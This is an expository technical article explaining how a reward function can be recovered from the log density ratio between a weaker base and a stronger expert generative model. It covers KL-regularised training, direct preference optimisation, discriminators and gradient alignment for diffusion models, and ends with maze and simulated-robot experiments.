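# Learning reward functions from a weaker and a stronger generative model

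## What a reward function is and how two models can imply one

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Engineers use reward functions to train systems whose work is easier to judge than to specify, such as a walking robot or a helpful chatbot. They usually fit the function to human judgments, but they can also fit it to the difference between two generative models. A generative model is a program that produces new samples, such as texts, images or plans of movement, resembling the data it learned from. The base model is weaker or untuned, and the expert model is stronger or tuned. If whatever the expert does more often than the base is better, engineers can derive a reward function from the difference between the two models with a few lines of algebra.

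### Policies, trajectories and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns each state into probabilities for the possible actions. The thermostat's policy starts close to random and, over many runs, settles on heating the room when it is cold. The sequence of states and actions in one run is called a trajectory.

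A policy running in its environment is a generative model because it gives every possible trajectory a probability, and each run draws one sample. The same mathematics therefore covers robots and chatbots. In the standard setup for language models, as Lambert describes it, the prompt serves as the state, the complete answer is a single action, and the whole answer receives one reward. Below, x is anything a model produces (a trajectory, a picture, or an answer to a given prompt), and base(x) and expert(x) are the probabilities that the base and expert models give it.

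### Rewards from comparisons and from demonstrations

A programmer can write down the thermostat's reward in one line. Nobody can do that for a helpful answer, so developers collect comparisons instead: people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these picks to rewards. If two answers have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that a judge prefers a is

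P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts a network, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, until the judges' actual choices are as probable as possible. Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing.

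Developers then train the language model to earn a high reward. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, made ChatGPT possible. Lambert describes it as now one of several training stages, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Humans also do less of the judging than they used to. In most of the popular comparison datasets for training directly on preferences, a strong language model judges the answers.

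Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations of competent behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. Behavioural cloning is a simpler alternative that copies the demonstrator's action in each state. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that small errors in cloning lead the learned policy into states the demonstrations never covered, where it makes larger errors. A reward function avoids this problem because it ranks entire trajectories.

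Many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, including the demonstrator's. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) studied how much a ranking reduces this ambiguity. They treated the reward as a weighted sum of features and measured ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights that fit the evidence. They proved that a complete ranking of policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best policy, and can leave less. Examples of worse behaviour can therefore help identify the reward if they are known to be worse, and a base model can supply any number of them.

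### From a reward to an expert and back

Training against a learned reward needs a brake. The reward is accurate only near the samples that went into fitting it, and a model that wanders far away can engage in reward hacking, which means raising the learned reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The usual brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a candidate model q, KL(q ‖ base) is the average of log[q(x)/base(x)] over samples drawn from q. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Training then looks for the q that maximises

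J(q) = average of r(x) under q − β · KL(q ‖ base),

where the positive number β sets the price of drifting.

This problem has an exact solution. Take the base model, multiply the probability of each output by exp(r(x)/β), and divide by a constant Z so that the results add up to one:

expert(x) = base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β · log[expert(x)/base(x)] + β · log Z.

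To see that no other model does better, put this expression for r(x) into J(q). The base probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ expert).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when q equals the expert, so the expert is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from the same fact, that a KL divergence is never negative. The result requires only that the base model give every output some probability and that Z be finite, which is automatic if the reward has an upper limit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula by calculus and describes the optimum as the base policy exponentially tilted by the reward. Dymetman traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov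 in 2007, and remarks that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

The later cases all depend on the expression for r(x). It is usually used to get an expert from a base model and a reward, but it can also be used to get a reward from a base model and an expert. That reward is the log density ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the expert gives a sample to the probability the base model gives it.

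In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) turned the backward reading into a training method. They substituted the expression for r(x) into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the term β · log Z cancels because the formula depends only on differences in reward. The resulting loss trains the language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward network. The log density ratio between the tuned model and its starting point then serves as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has a corresponding log density ratio that yields the same preferences and the same optimal model.

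A pair of models does not determine the reward's additive constant or its scale. For a language model, the constant depends on the prompt through Z, so the log density ratio can rank two answers to the same prompt but not answers to different prompts. The scale is unknown because multiplying the reward and β by the same positive factor leaves the optimal model unchanged, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes. The pair therefore determines only r(x)/β, up to the constant. Setting β = 1 by convention and dropping the constant makes the reward log[expert(x)/base(x)].

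The algebra does not depend on where the expert came from. In preference training, the expert is trained from the base model, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning beyond Teacher* that this is unnecessary and that the two models may even differ in size. Any two models that can produce the same outputs have a log density ratio, and the expert is optimal for that ratio by construction. Whether the ratio should be called a reward depends on whether the expert's tendencies are actually better.

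### An example with three outputs

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs, A, B and C. The base model favours A and the expert favours C.

| Output | Base | Expert | Expert ÷ base | Log density ratio | Base × exp(log density ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.5 |

The last column matches the expert's probabilities exactly, and since it already sums to one, Z is 1. Output B has a reward of zero even though the expert produces it more often than A. The reward measures only the change from base to expert, so it does not capture behavior the two models share, however good or bad that behavior is.

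With β = 1, the expert is the best compromise under the objective J. Matching the expert gives an average reward of 0.27, and subtracting the KL divergence of 0.27 leaves a total of 0. Staying at the base gives a reward of −0.27 with no divergence, for a total of −0.27. Producing C every time gives the full reward of 0.92, but the divergence is 1.61, so the total falls to −0.69. If β drops to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, the optimum moves to about 0.05, 0.18 and 0.77. The tuned model then differs from the base in the same direction as the expert, but by more.

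If the base model gave C a probability of zero, no finite reward could raise it, because reweighting multiplies the base probability and zero times any number is zero.

### Computing the ratio from probabilities

Real models have far too many possible outputs to list in a table, and how a researcher computes the ratio depends on what information the two models make available. The ratio is easiest to compute for language models, which write an answer token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and assign a probability to each token. Adding up the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer, and subtracting the base model's total from the expert's gives the log density ratio. This takes one pass through each model and no training. It does require access to the probabilities, which Yang and colleagues observe are often expensive or impossible to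 obtain from large teacher models.

### Learning the ratio from samples

Samples alone are enough if one trains a classifier on them. Mix equal numbers of samples from the expert and the base, label each with its origin, and train a network to predict the label. Such a network is a discriminator. Among all the copies of a given output x in the mixture, the share that came from the expert is

D(x) = expert(x) / [expert(x) + base(x)].

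The standard loss for this task, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probability equals D(x). A logistic classifier does not output that probability directly. It outputs a number called the logit and passes it through the logistic function σ. Undoing σ gives the best possible logit:

logit(x) = log[D(x) / (1 − D(x))] = log[expert(x)/base(x)].

So the logit of the best classifier is the log density ratio. In the example, 100 samples from each model would contain on average 50 copies of C from the expert and 20 from the base. The best classifier therefore gives C a probability of 50/70, or 0.71, of coming from the expert, and the logit is 0.92, as in the table. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) also gives the derivation for unequal classes. If expert samples make up a share w of the mixture, every logit shifts by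 log[w/(1 − w)], another constant that does no harm to a reward.

Actual classifiers only approximate the best one. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that if a classifier's loss is close to the lowest achievable, its output is the exact density ratio of two distributions close to the true ones. But they are only close on average, so the ratio can still have large errors on rare outputs. Arenz and Neumann warn that the ratio is hard to estimate in high-dimensional problems, especially in regions with no samples from either distribution. A model trained against the reward may well move into such regions.

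Imitation learning has used discriminators as rewards for a decade. Ho and Ermon trained a discriminator to tell a learner's actions from an expert's, updated the learner towards behaviour that the discriminator classed as expert, and repeated the two steps. Their experts were themselves models, trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true objective. On most of the simulated-robot tasks, the learner nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Arenz and Neumann argue that this reward is specific to the current learner and can become invalid as soon as the learner changes much. Using a fixed base model avoids this problem, but the reward then never adapts as the learner changes.

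Brown and colleagues came closer to the idea of a fixed weaker and stronger party. They cloned a mediocre demonstrator, then replaced a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones. Less noise meant a better rank, so the rankings required no human effort. They fitted a reward to these rankings with a Bradley–Terry loss on whole trajectories and trained a new policy on it. In the best of three training runs, the new policy beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks (two simulated robots and seven Atari games), with Pong the exception. In Q\*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points, so that score is weak evidence of skill. The method depends on the assumption that more noise means worse play. This held nearly without exception when they checked it in their own tasks, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) cautions that it may fail in more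 complex domains.

### Matching scores in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate most AI images and can also plan movements. The probability of a sample is harder to get from them than from language models, but they do estimate a related quantity called the score. Training gradually adds noise to each example until nothing of it remains, and a network learns to reverse this process. At each noise level, the network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density with respect to the noisy sample. It gives the direction in which a small change to the sample increases its probability density fastest. To generate an image or trajectory, the model starts from pure noise and follows the score in many small steps until the result is clean.

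Because generation is gradual, another network can influence it along the way. In classifier guidance, as Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023), in *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, set it out, the sampler adds the gradient of a scoring network ρ to the model's own score at every step:

guided score = base score + ω · gradient of ρ,

where ω, the guidance scale, controls how hard ρ pushes. If ρ estimates how likely a noisy plan is to end in success, guidance steers the model towards successful plans.

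Now let ω be 1 and let ρ be log[expert(x)/base(x)], the log density ratio of two diffusion models at the current noise level. Its gradient is the expert's score minus the base's score. Adding this gradient to the base's score gives the expert's score, so the guided base model generates as the expert would. A researcher who has both scores can compute their difference at any point and train ρ until its gradient matches, a procedure called gradient alignment. The gradient determines ρ only up to a constant, which is enough for a reward. Nuti and colleagues call the result a relative reward because it turns this particular base model into this particular expert.

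## Fitting a reward to the difference between two diffusion models

Nuti and colleagues got the idea of a relative reward from work on planning. In 2022, Janner and colleagues built Diffuser, a diffusion model that plans by generating a whole sequence of future states and actions at once. Engineers can get good plans from such a model by training it on an expert's trajectories, or by training it on ordinary trajectories and steering it with a reward. If both methods produce the same plans, the reward must account for the whole difference between the ordinary model and the expert one. Someone who has both models but no reward should then be able to infer the reward from them.

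The goal is to find a function ρ(x, t) that turns the base model into the expert through classifier guidance. Here x is a noisy sample and t is its noise level, which runs from T for pure noise down to 0 for a clean sample. The function depends on t because nearly all denoising steps work on samples that still contain noise.

### The correction that turns one process into the other

In continuous form, a diffusion model generates a sample by following a stochastic differential equation, which describes movement that is partly systematic and partly random:

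dx = [f(x, t) − g(t)² · score(x, t)] dt + g(t) dw.

Over a short time dt, the sample moves according to the bracketed term, called the drift, and receives new random noise dw scaled by g(t). Time runs backwards from T to 0, so dt is negative and the minus sign in front of the score moves the sample towards higher density. The functions f and g come from the process that adds noise during training. If the base and the expert share that process, only their scores differ. Guidance at scale 1 adds ∇ρ, the gradient of ρ with respect to x, to the base's score.

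Nuti and colleagues consider two processes with the same starting point, the same g and the same random noise, but different drifts. They prove that adding a correction h to the first drift makes the first process coincide with the second at every moment, with probability one, if and only if h is the second drift minus the first. The result assumes that the drifts and h are Lipschitz, meaning that their values at two points differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the points.

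Adding the difference between the two drifts to the first drift gives the second equation. That equation has only one solution for a given start and given noise, so this correction works. To show that it is the only one, suppose that another correction also worked. Each path is the sum of its drift and its noise so far. The noise is the same in both paths and cancels, so the accumulated gap between the other correction and the drift difference is zero at all times. The gap itself must then be zero along the path. Random noise can carry the path close to any point in space, so the two corrections agree everywhere.

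For two diffusion models, f cancels out of the difference in drifts. What remains is −g² times the difference in scores, and guidance contributes −g² times ∇ρ. The two are equal when

∇ρ(x, t) = expert score(x, t) − base score(x, t).

Matching the whole path is stricter than matching the distribution of the samples, and other corrections can match the distribution without matching the path. Suppose the samples follow an isotropic two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin. A correction that rotates them around the origin moves each point along a circle of equal density, so it changes the individual paths but not the distribution. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* (2024) generalises this example by showing that, under a given density, a vector field splits into a gradient and a remainder that has no effect on the distribution,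 and that sampling is exact if the gradient part equals the true score. Guidance by a reward can only add a gradient, and the score difference is the only gradient that reproduces the expert's distribution at every noise level. Matching the distributions therefore leads to the same reward as matching the paths.

### When a scalar function exists

The correction at each point x is a vector with one component per coordinate of x, whereas a reward is a single number at each point. A vector field is conservative if it is the gradient of some scalar function.

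Exact scores are gradients, and so is the difference between two of them, so ρ exists when both models are exact. To recover it, one adds up the score difference along a path from a fixed reference point to x:

ρ(x, t) = ∫ [expert score(x′, t) − base score(x′, t)] · dx′.

The integral of a conservative field between two points is the same along every path. Changing the reference point only adds a constant to ρ, so ρ is unique up to one constant at each noise level. Ignoring that constant, ρ is log[expert_t(x)/base_t(x)], where expert_t and base_t are the two models' distributions of noisy samples at noise level t.

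The argument applies only to noise levels above zero. Clean data may occupy only a thin part of the space, as realistic images do among all possible grids of pixels, and outside that part the log density has no gradient. Any amount of Gaussian noise spreads the data over the whole space. Nuti and colleagues also need the scores to be Lipschitz. For a single data point, the Lipschitz constant of the noisy score is one divided by the variance of the noise, which grows without limit as the noise vanishes. They therefore assume that sampling stops slightly before the noise reaches zero.

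ρ can be interpreted as a reward if the expert behaves like the base model conditioned on success. By Bayes's rule, the expert's probability for a trajectory is then the base model's probability times the chance that the trajectory is a success, divided by a constant. The log density ratio is therefore the log-probability of success plus a constant. Nuti and colleagues treat reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference, and in that framework this log-probability is the trajectory's total reward.

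When the two models generate single actions in a given state, each state has its own constant, just as each prompt does for a language model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, using a diffusion model as the expert and a simple distribution with a known score as the base. They prove that matching gradients over actions leaves an unknown offset for each state, which they estimate by training another network on the relation between the values of consecutive states. Removing this network made the results worse on every task where they tried it.

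### Trained networks and the nearest gradient

A trained score network only approximates the true score, and its errors need not form a gradient. The network outputs one number per coordinate, and nothing in the usual architecture ties these outputs to a common scalar function. Querol, Hayashi and Nagahara (2026), in *Give Me a Brake!*, describe a simple test based on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. If the Jacobian is symmetric at every point, the field is a gradient; otherwise, the field contains rotation. For example, the field (−y, x), whose arrows circle the origin, is not a gradient. Its integral once counterclockwise around the unit circle is 2π, but the integral of a gradient around a closed loop must be zero because the scalar function returns to its starting value.

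In practice the rotation can be small. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) measured the non-conservative part of score networks trained on physics problems. It was orders of magnitude smaller than in a random field but orders of magnitude larger than in a conservative one. A low value doesn't prove that the score is accurate, because a wrong score can also be a perfect gradient. Developers could remove the rotation by building the score network as the gradient of a scalar network. Querol and colleagues cite work by Salimans and Ho in which such networks matched unconstrained ones of comparable design.

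Some newer generative models do not receive the noise level as an input. Two such models could lack an exact relative reward even if neither had any approximation error. Querol and colleagues show that a model of this kind learns an average of the exact fields at all noise levels, with weights that depend on the sample. Each of these fields is a gradient, but the weighted average need not be. The argument for ρ requires models that receive the noise level as an input, as standard diffusion models do.

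Nuti and colleagues deal with rotation by finding the gradient nearest to the score difference. They treat each vector field as a point in a space where the squared distance between two fields is the squared length of their difference, integrated over all x. Sums and multiples of gradients are also gradients, so the gradients form a flat subspace. The perpendicular from the score difference to this subspace meets it at exactly one point, which is the nearest gradient, called the optimal relative reward gradient h_t.

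For the perpendicular to have a landing point, the subspace must include the limits of sequences of gradients, and such a limit may not be the gradient of a well-behaved function. The definition therefore allows a tolerance. For any ε > 0, an ε-relative reward is a function ρ that satisfies

∫ ‖∇ρ(x, t) − h_t(x)‖² dx < ε

at every noise level above zero. Nuti and colleagues prove that smooth functions can come this close to h_t for any ε, provided that the score difference is square-integrable. This means that the integral of its squared length over the whole space is finite, a condition that fails in the worked example further on.

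### The loss and its second derivative

The training loss follows the same idea. If θ stands for the weights of the reward network, then

L(θ) = average of ‖∇ρ_θ(x_t, t) − [expert score(x_t, t) − base score(x_t, t)]‖²,

where the average runs over noise levels t, drawn uniformly, and over noisy samples x_t at that level.

Minimising this loss discards any rotation in the score difference. Suppose that errors in two networks produce the difference (2 − 0.1y, 0.1x), and that the training points follow a standard two-dimensional Gaussian. The best fit is ρ = 2x, whose gradient is (2, 0). The rotating part, (−0.1y, 0.1x), leaves an average squared error of 0.02, which neither a larger network nor longer training can reduce.

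Ordinary training differentiates a network's output with respect to its weights. Here the loss contains the gradient of ρ with respect to its input, so training has to differentiate that gradient with respect to the weights. For example, if ρ(x) = θx² with a single weight θ, the gradient in x is 2θx, and its derivative in θ is 2x. Standard software does this automatically by running backwards through the network twice. The network should have smooth activation functions, because the common ReLU activation would make it piecewise linear, with a gradient that is constant on each piece and jumps between them.

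### Two training algorithms

Nuti and colleagues give one algorithm for the case in which the models' training data are available:

1. Draw a batch of clean samples from the data.
2. Draw a noise level for each sample and add that much noise.
3. Run both diffusion models on the noisy samples and subtract the base's score from the expert's.
4. Compute the gradient of ρ at the same noisy samples.
5. Adjust the weights of ρ to reduce the average squared distance between the two, and repeat with a new batch.

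With only the two models at hand, a variant generates its own data:

1. Start from pure noise and choose one of the models to lead the run.
2. Apply one denoising step of the base and, separately, one of the expert to the same noisy sample.
3. Store the noisy sample, its noise level and both results.
4. Continue from the leading model's result until the sample is clean.
5. After equally many runs led by each model, pool the stored records and train ρ so that its gradient at each noisy sample matches the expert's result minus the base's.

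The variant runs the diffusion models only to collect data, then trains the reward network on the stored numbers. The data covers the places the base model visits as well as those the expert visits.

Neither algorithm runs an agent in an environment or a simulator, and, unlike Ho and Ermon's method, neither alternates between updating a reward and updating a learner. Chen and colleagues describe this loop, which is typical of inverse reinforcement learning, as computationally demanding and a source of instability. Gradient alignment fits the reward once, against two fixed models. Nuti and colleagues report that training a diffusion planner took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, while fitting a reward took about two hours for mazes and four and a half for simulated robots. Chen and colleagues, who also avoid the loop, found their method two to three times as fast as the fastest alternative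 in most of their tests.

### Which way to subtract

Nuti and colleagues set the probability that a step is optimal to exp(−r), where r is zero or positive. A larger r makes the step less likely to be optimal, so r acts as a penalty. The usual convention is exp(r), with r at or below zero. The function ρ stands for the log-probability of optimality, so a higher ρ is better under either convention.

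A second reversal concerns the training target. Nuti and colleagues found that fitting ρ to the difference between denoised means, each model's average result after one denoising step, worked slightly better than fitting it to the difference between scores. In the standard discrete formulation, the denoised mean is

mean(x_t) = [x_t + β_t · score(x_t)] / √(1 − β_t),

where β_t is the variance of the noise that this step removes. The expert's mean minus the base's mean is therefore a positive multiple of the expert's score minus the base's score. Their second algorithm subtracts in this order. But an appendix to the same paper gives the loss with the base's mean minus the expert's. The slip comes from a formula for the mean that has the score in the place of the predicted noise. As Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling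 in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note, the predicted noise is approximately the score times a negative number, so the swap flips the sign. A programmer who followed the appendix literally, with correctly computed means, would get the reward upside down, and guidance would push the base away from the expert. The safe rule is expert minus base throughout.

The appendix also describes the two targets as equivalent up to a scale factor, β_t/√(1 − β_t), which changes with the noise level. The two rewards therefore agree up to scale at any one level, but they divide the guidance differently between early and late denoising steps.

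### Rewards for single steps

A score for a whole trajectory does not say which actions earned it. To find out, Nuti and colleagues build ρ from a smaller network g that looks at one state and one action at a time:

ρ(trajectory, t) = average of g(state, action, t) over the steps of the trajectory.

After training, g(state, action, 0) is the reward for a single step. In most of the mazes, g instead scored windows of four steps, and the scores of all the windows in a 256-step plan were averaged.

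This additive form is well founded for clean trajectories. If two policies act in the same environment, the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel in the ratio, so the log density ratio of a trajectory is a sum over steps of log[expert(action | state)/base(action | state)]. At higher noise levels the additive form is only an approximation, because one noisy step carries information about its neighbours. Reading the reward at t = 0 is also a small extrapolation, since the theory excludes that level and the second algorithm never trains on it.

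The step scores can differ from the reward that the expert was pursuing. Let V(s) be the best total that an agent can expect from state s onwards, net of the penalty for departing from the base. For an optimal expert in a predictable environment without discounting, a formula that Chen and colleagues use gives

log[expert(action | s)/base(action | s)] = r(s, action) + V(next state) − V(s),

with the price of drifting set to 1. A move that earns nothing but brings the agent closer to its goal can therefore have a positive score. Over a whole trajectory the V terms cancel, except at the two ends, so the total is the true total reward plus a correction for the first and last states. Chen and colleagues recover the step reward itself by estimating the values separately and subtracting them.

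### An example with two Gaussians

Let the base produce numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and let the expert produce numbers from N(2, 1). The log density ratio is

ρ(x) = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2.

The reward rises steadily to the right and is zero at x = 1, halfway between the two means.

Now add noise by setting x_t = a·x + √(1 − a²)·ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 for clean samples to 0 for pure noise. The noisy base samples still follow N(0, 1), and the noisy expert samples follow N(2a, 1). Their scores are −x_t and −(x_t − 2a), and the difference is 2a at every point. The log density ratio at this noise level is

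ρ(x_t) = 2a·x_t − 2a².

| a | Gradient | ρ at x_t = 0 | ρ at x_t = 1 | ρ at x_t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clean) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 0 (pure noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward flattens as the noise grows, because a very noisy sample holds little information about where it will end up. Adding the gradient to the base's score gives −x_t + 2a, which is exactly the expert's score. A guidance scale of ω gives −x_t + 2aω, the score for an expert with mean 2ω, so a scale of 1.5 would overshoot to a mean of 3.

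The noisy reward is an average over the clean samples that the noisy one might become. Given x_t, the base's clean sample follows a Gaussian with mean a·x_t and variance 1 − a². The average of exp(2x) under a Gaussian with mean m and variance v is exp(2m + 2v), so

log E_base[exp(ρ(x)) | x_t] = 2a·x_t + 2(1 − a²) − 2 = 2a·x_t − 2a².

This is the same function as before. The agreement does not depend on the Gaussians. The expert's density for clean samples is base(x) · exp(ρ(x)), and both models' samples receive noise in the same way. Summing over all the clean samples that could have led to x_t gives

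expert_t(x_t) = base_t(x_t) · E_base[exp(ρ(x)) | x_t].

Lu and colleagues prove this relation for any reward, using energies, which are rewards with the opposite sign. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) calls the logarithm of the average the soft value function. At t = 0 this function equals the reward, and at higher noise levels it measures how promising an unfinished sample is under the base model. Because it averages exponentials, a small chance of a very high reward counts for more than it would in a plain average.

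Developers who tune an image generator on a known reward use the same relation in the opposite direction, from reward to model. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many tuning methods amount to training the model's score towards the original score plus the gradient of the value function, divided by the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The reward is known for clean samples, but computing the exact gradient at noisy levels is infeasible in high dimensions. A common shortcut is to apply the reward to the model's best guess of the finished sample, which Lee and colleagues find is badly biased when the noise is heavy. An expert model makes the shortcut unnecessary, because the difference between its score and the original model's gives this scaled gradient at every noise level, provided both scores are accurate.

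### Where the theory and the training loss part ways

The projection result does not cover the Gaussian example, even though its two models are about as simple as a pair can be. At each noise level the score difference is the constant 2a. The integral of (2a)² over the whole line is infinite, so the difference is not square-integrable, and the distance that defines the nearest gradient does not exist.

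The condition can also fail when the data are bounded. With noise added as above, the score difference equals a/(1 − a²) times the gap between the two models' best guesses of the clean sample. Suppose the base data consist of the points −1 and 1, and the expert data of the point 1 alone. For a noisy sample far to the left, the base's best guess is close to −1 while the expert's is 1. The gap stays near 2 however far left the sample lies, so the integral is again infinite. In any number of dimensions, the condition fails if the expert's data stop short of the base's in some direction. This may well happen when the expert always heads for one goal and the base wanders everywhere. Nuti and colleagues state the condition explicitly, and an earlier project report on the work lists this proposition as one that could be strengthened.

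The training loss does not have this problem because it averages over samples, so each region counts in proportion to its share of the data. In the Gaussian example, the average squared length of the score difference is 4a², which is finite, and the loss falls to zero at the correct ρ. *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models* uses the same weighting for its split into a gradient and a remainder. Defining the relative reward with that weighting would cover the Gaussian example. It would also be more sensible, since the unweighted distance depends mostly on how the two networks behave in places no sample reaches.

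If the score difference is a gradient, the choice of weights does not matter, because the same ρ fits it perfectly everywhere. If the difference also has a rotational part, the nearest gradient depends on where the training points lie. Ideally, these would be the points that the expert passes through as it generates. The part of the difference that the gradient leaves out would then have no effect on the expert's distribution, and the guided base would still generate as the expert does. The second algorithm takes half its points from runs that follow the base, so this guarantee does not hold exactly.

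Because the loss is weighted by the data, at low noise it does not determine which of two well-separated clusters has the higher reward. Suppose the base draws half its samples from N(−10, 1) and half from N(10, 1), while the expert draws a tenth from the left cluster and nine tenths from the right. The true reward is about −1.6 on the left and 0.6 on the right. Within each cluster the two models have almost identical scores, so on nearly clean samples the loss pushes the reward's gradient toward zero. The entire rise of 2.2 occurs in the gap between the clusters, where the density is about exp(−50) times its peak and training points almost never fall.

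Heavier noise brings the clusters together. At a = 0.1 their centres are at −1 and 1, the samples overlap, and the score difference shows the expert's preference clearly. Guidance passes through these noise levels before it reaches a clean sample, so it can still send most samples to the right. Ranking finished samples with ρ at t = 0 doesn't use the noisier levels, so it benefits from them only through whatever the network carries over in its shared weights. A discriminator trained on clean samples would learn the preference directly from how many of each model's samples fall in each cluster.

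## Tests in mazes and simulated robots, where the true reward is known

A reward can fit the difference between two models and still miss what the expert was pursuing. Researchers can check for this only in tasks whose true reward they know. In 2023 Nuti and colleagues checked this on mazes and simulated robots from D4RL, a public collection of tasks and recorded behaviour for reinforcement learning. They did not use the true reward when fitting the learned one.

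### Finding the goal in a maze

In each maze, a program steers a ball to a goal by controlling its acceleration. Nuti and colleagues used four layouts, which were an open room, a U-shaped corridor, a medium maze and a large one. For each layout, they trained a base model on trajectories with random starting points and goals. They then trained eight experts per layout, 32 in total, each on trajectories that all led to one fixed goal. The base model differed from the experts only in having no fixed destination, so a correct relative reward should single out the expert's goal.

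The researchers fitted a reward to each expert five times with different random seeds. To find where a reward peaked, they scored short pieces of the base model's training trajectories and averaged the scores of the pieces that crossed each cell of a grid. After light smoothing, the highest point lay within one cell of the true goal in 78.12% ± 6.40% of cases, or 125 out of 160. The two simpler layouts reached 78.75% and the two harder ones 77.50%, so extra walls made almost no difference. The margin of error treats all 160 results as independent, but each expert contributed five of them, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A one-cell tolerance is also easier to meet in a small maze than in a large one.

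A second test measured how well the reward alone distinguished expert trajectories from base trajectories. Nuti and colleagues held back a tenth of the data and trained a simple classifier whose only input was a trajectory's reward. Its accuracy ranged from 65.33% to 97.26% across experts, with a median of 84.49%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some base trajectories happen to head for the expert's goal, so even a perfect reward would give less than 100% accuracy, and a low accuracy doesn't prove that the reward is bad.

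These experiments used datasets of 10 million transitions (single steps of movement). In a smaller trial with 24 combinations of maze and goal, Nuti and colleagues used a thousandth of that data, 10 thousand transitions or a few dozen trajectories. The learned reward peaked in the right place in 75.0% of cases. With only 24 cases, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, so the true loss of accuracy could be zero or quite large, but the method clearly still worked.

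### Training new agents on the learned reward

Nuti and colleagues trained agents from scratch with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, because a reward can peak in the right place and still fail to guide an agent there. They trained some agents on the true reward and others on the learned one, and scored both groups with the true reward. This is a harder test than locating the peak, because the agent pursues high reward wherever it finds it, and no base model keeps it near familiar behaviour.

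| Maze | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 92.89 ± 11.79 | 76.45 ± 19.10 | 82% |
| U-shaped | 94.94 ± 8.89 | 74.52 ± 18.32 | 78% |
| Medium | 423.21 ± 51.30 | 276.10 ± 65.21 | 65% |
| Large | 388.76 ± 121.39 | 267.56 ± 98.45 | 69% |

On average, agents trained on the learned reward earned 73.72% of what agents trained on the true reward earned. A random policy earns close to zero, so the learned reward contained most of the information the agents needed. The shortfall was about a fifth in the two simple layouts and about a third in the medium and large mazes, even though the peaks were just as accurate there, possibly because a longer route passes more places where a slightly wrong reward can delay an agent. Results also varied a lot between runs, especially in the large maze.

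### Steering simulated robots

HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d are simulated robots that move in two dimensions and earn reward mainly for running forward quickly. In these tests, the two models differed in skill. Nuti and colleagues trained the base models on D4RL's medium-replay data, which record everything an agent did while learning to run moderately well, including its early failures. They trained the expert models on recordings of fully trained agents.

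Those agents had learned from the true reward, so the experiment can show whether the method recovers a reward that the expert learned from, but not whether a stronger model's behavior is good when nobody has specified what good means.

Nuti and colleagues used the learned reward to steer the base model through classifier guidance. The robot carried out the first action of each plan, and the model then planned again. For comparison, they steered the same base model with a discriminator, a network with the same architecture as the reward network but trained to predict whether a trajectory came from the base data or the expert data. Each result covers five random seeds with 512 runs each. They also applied the learned rewards to a better, medium-performance planner that they had not used to fit those rewards.

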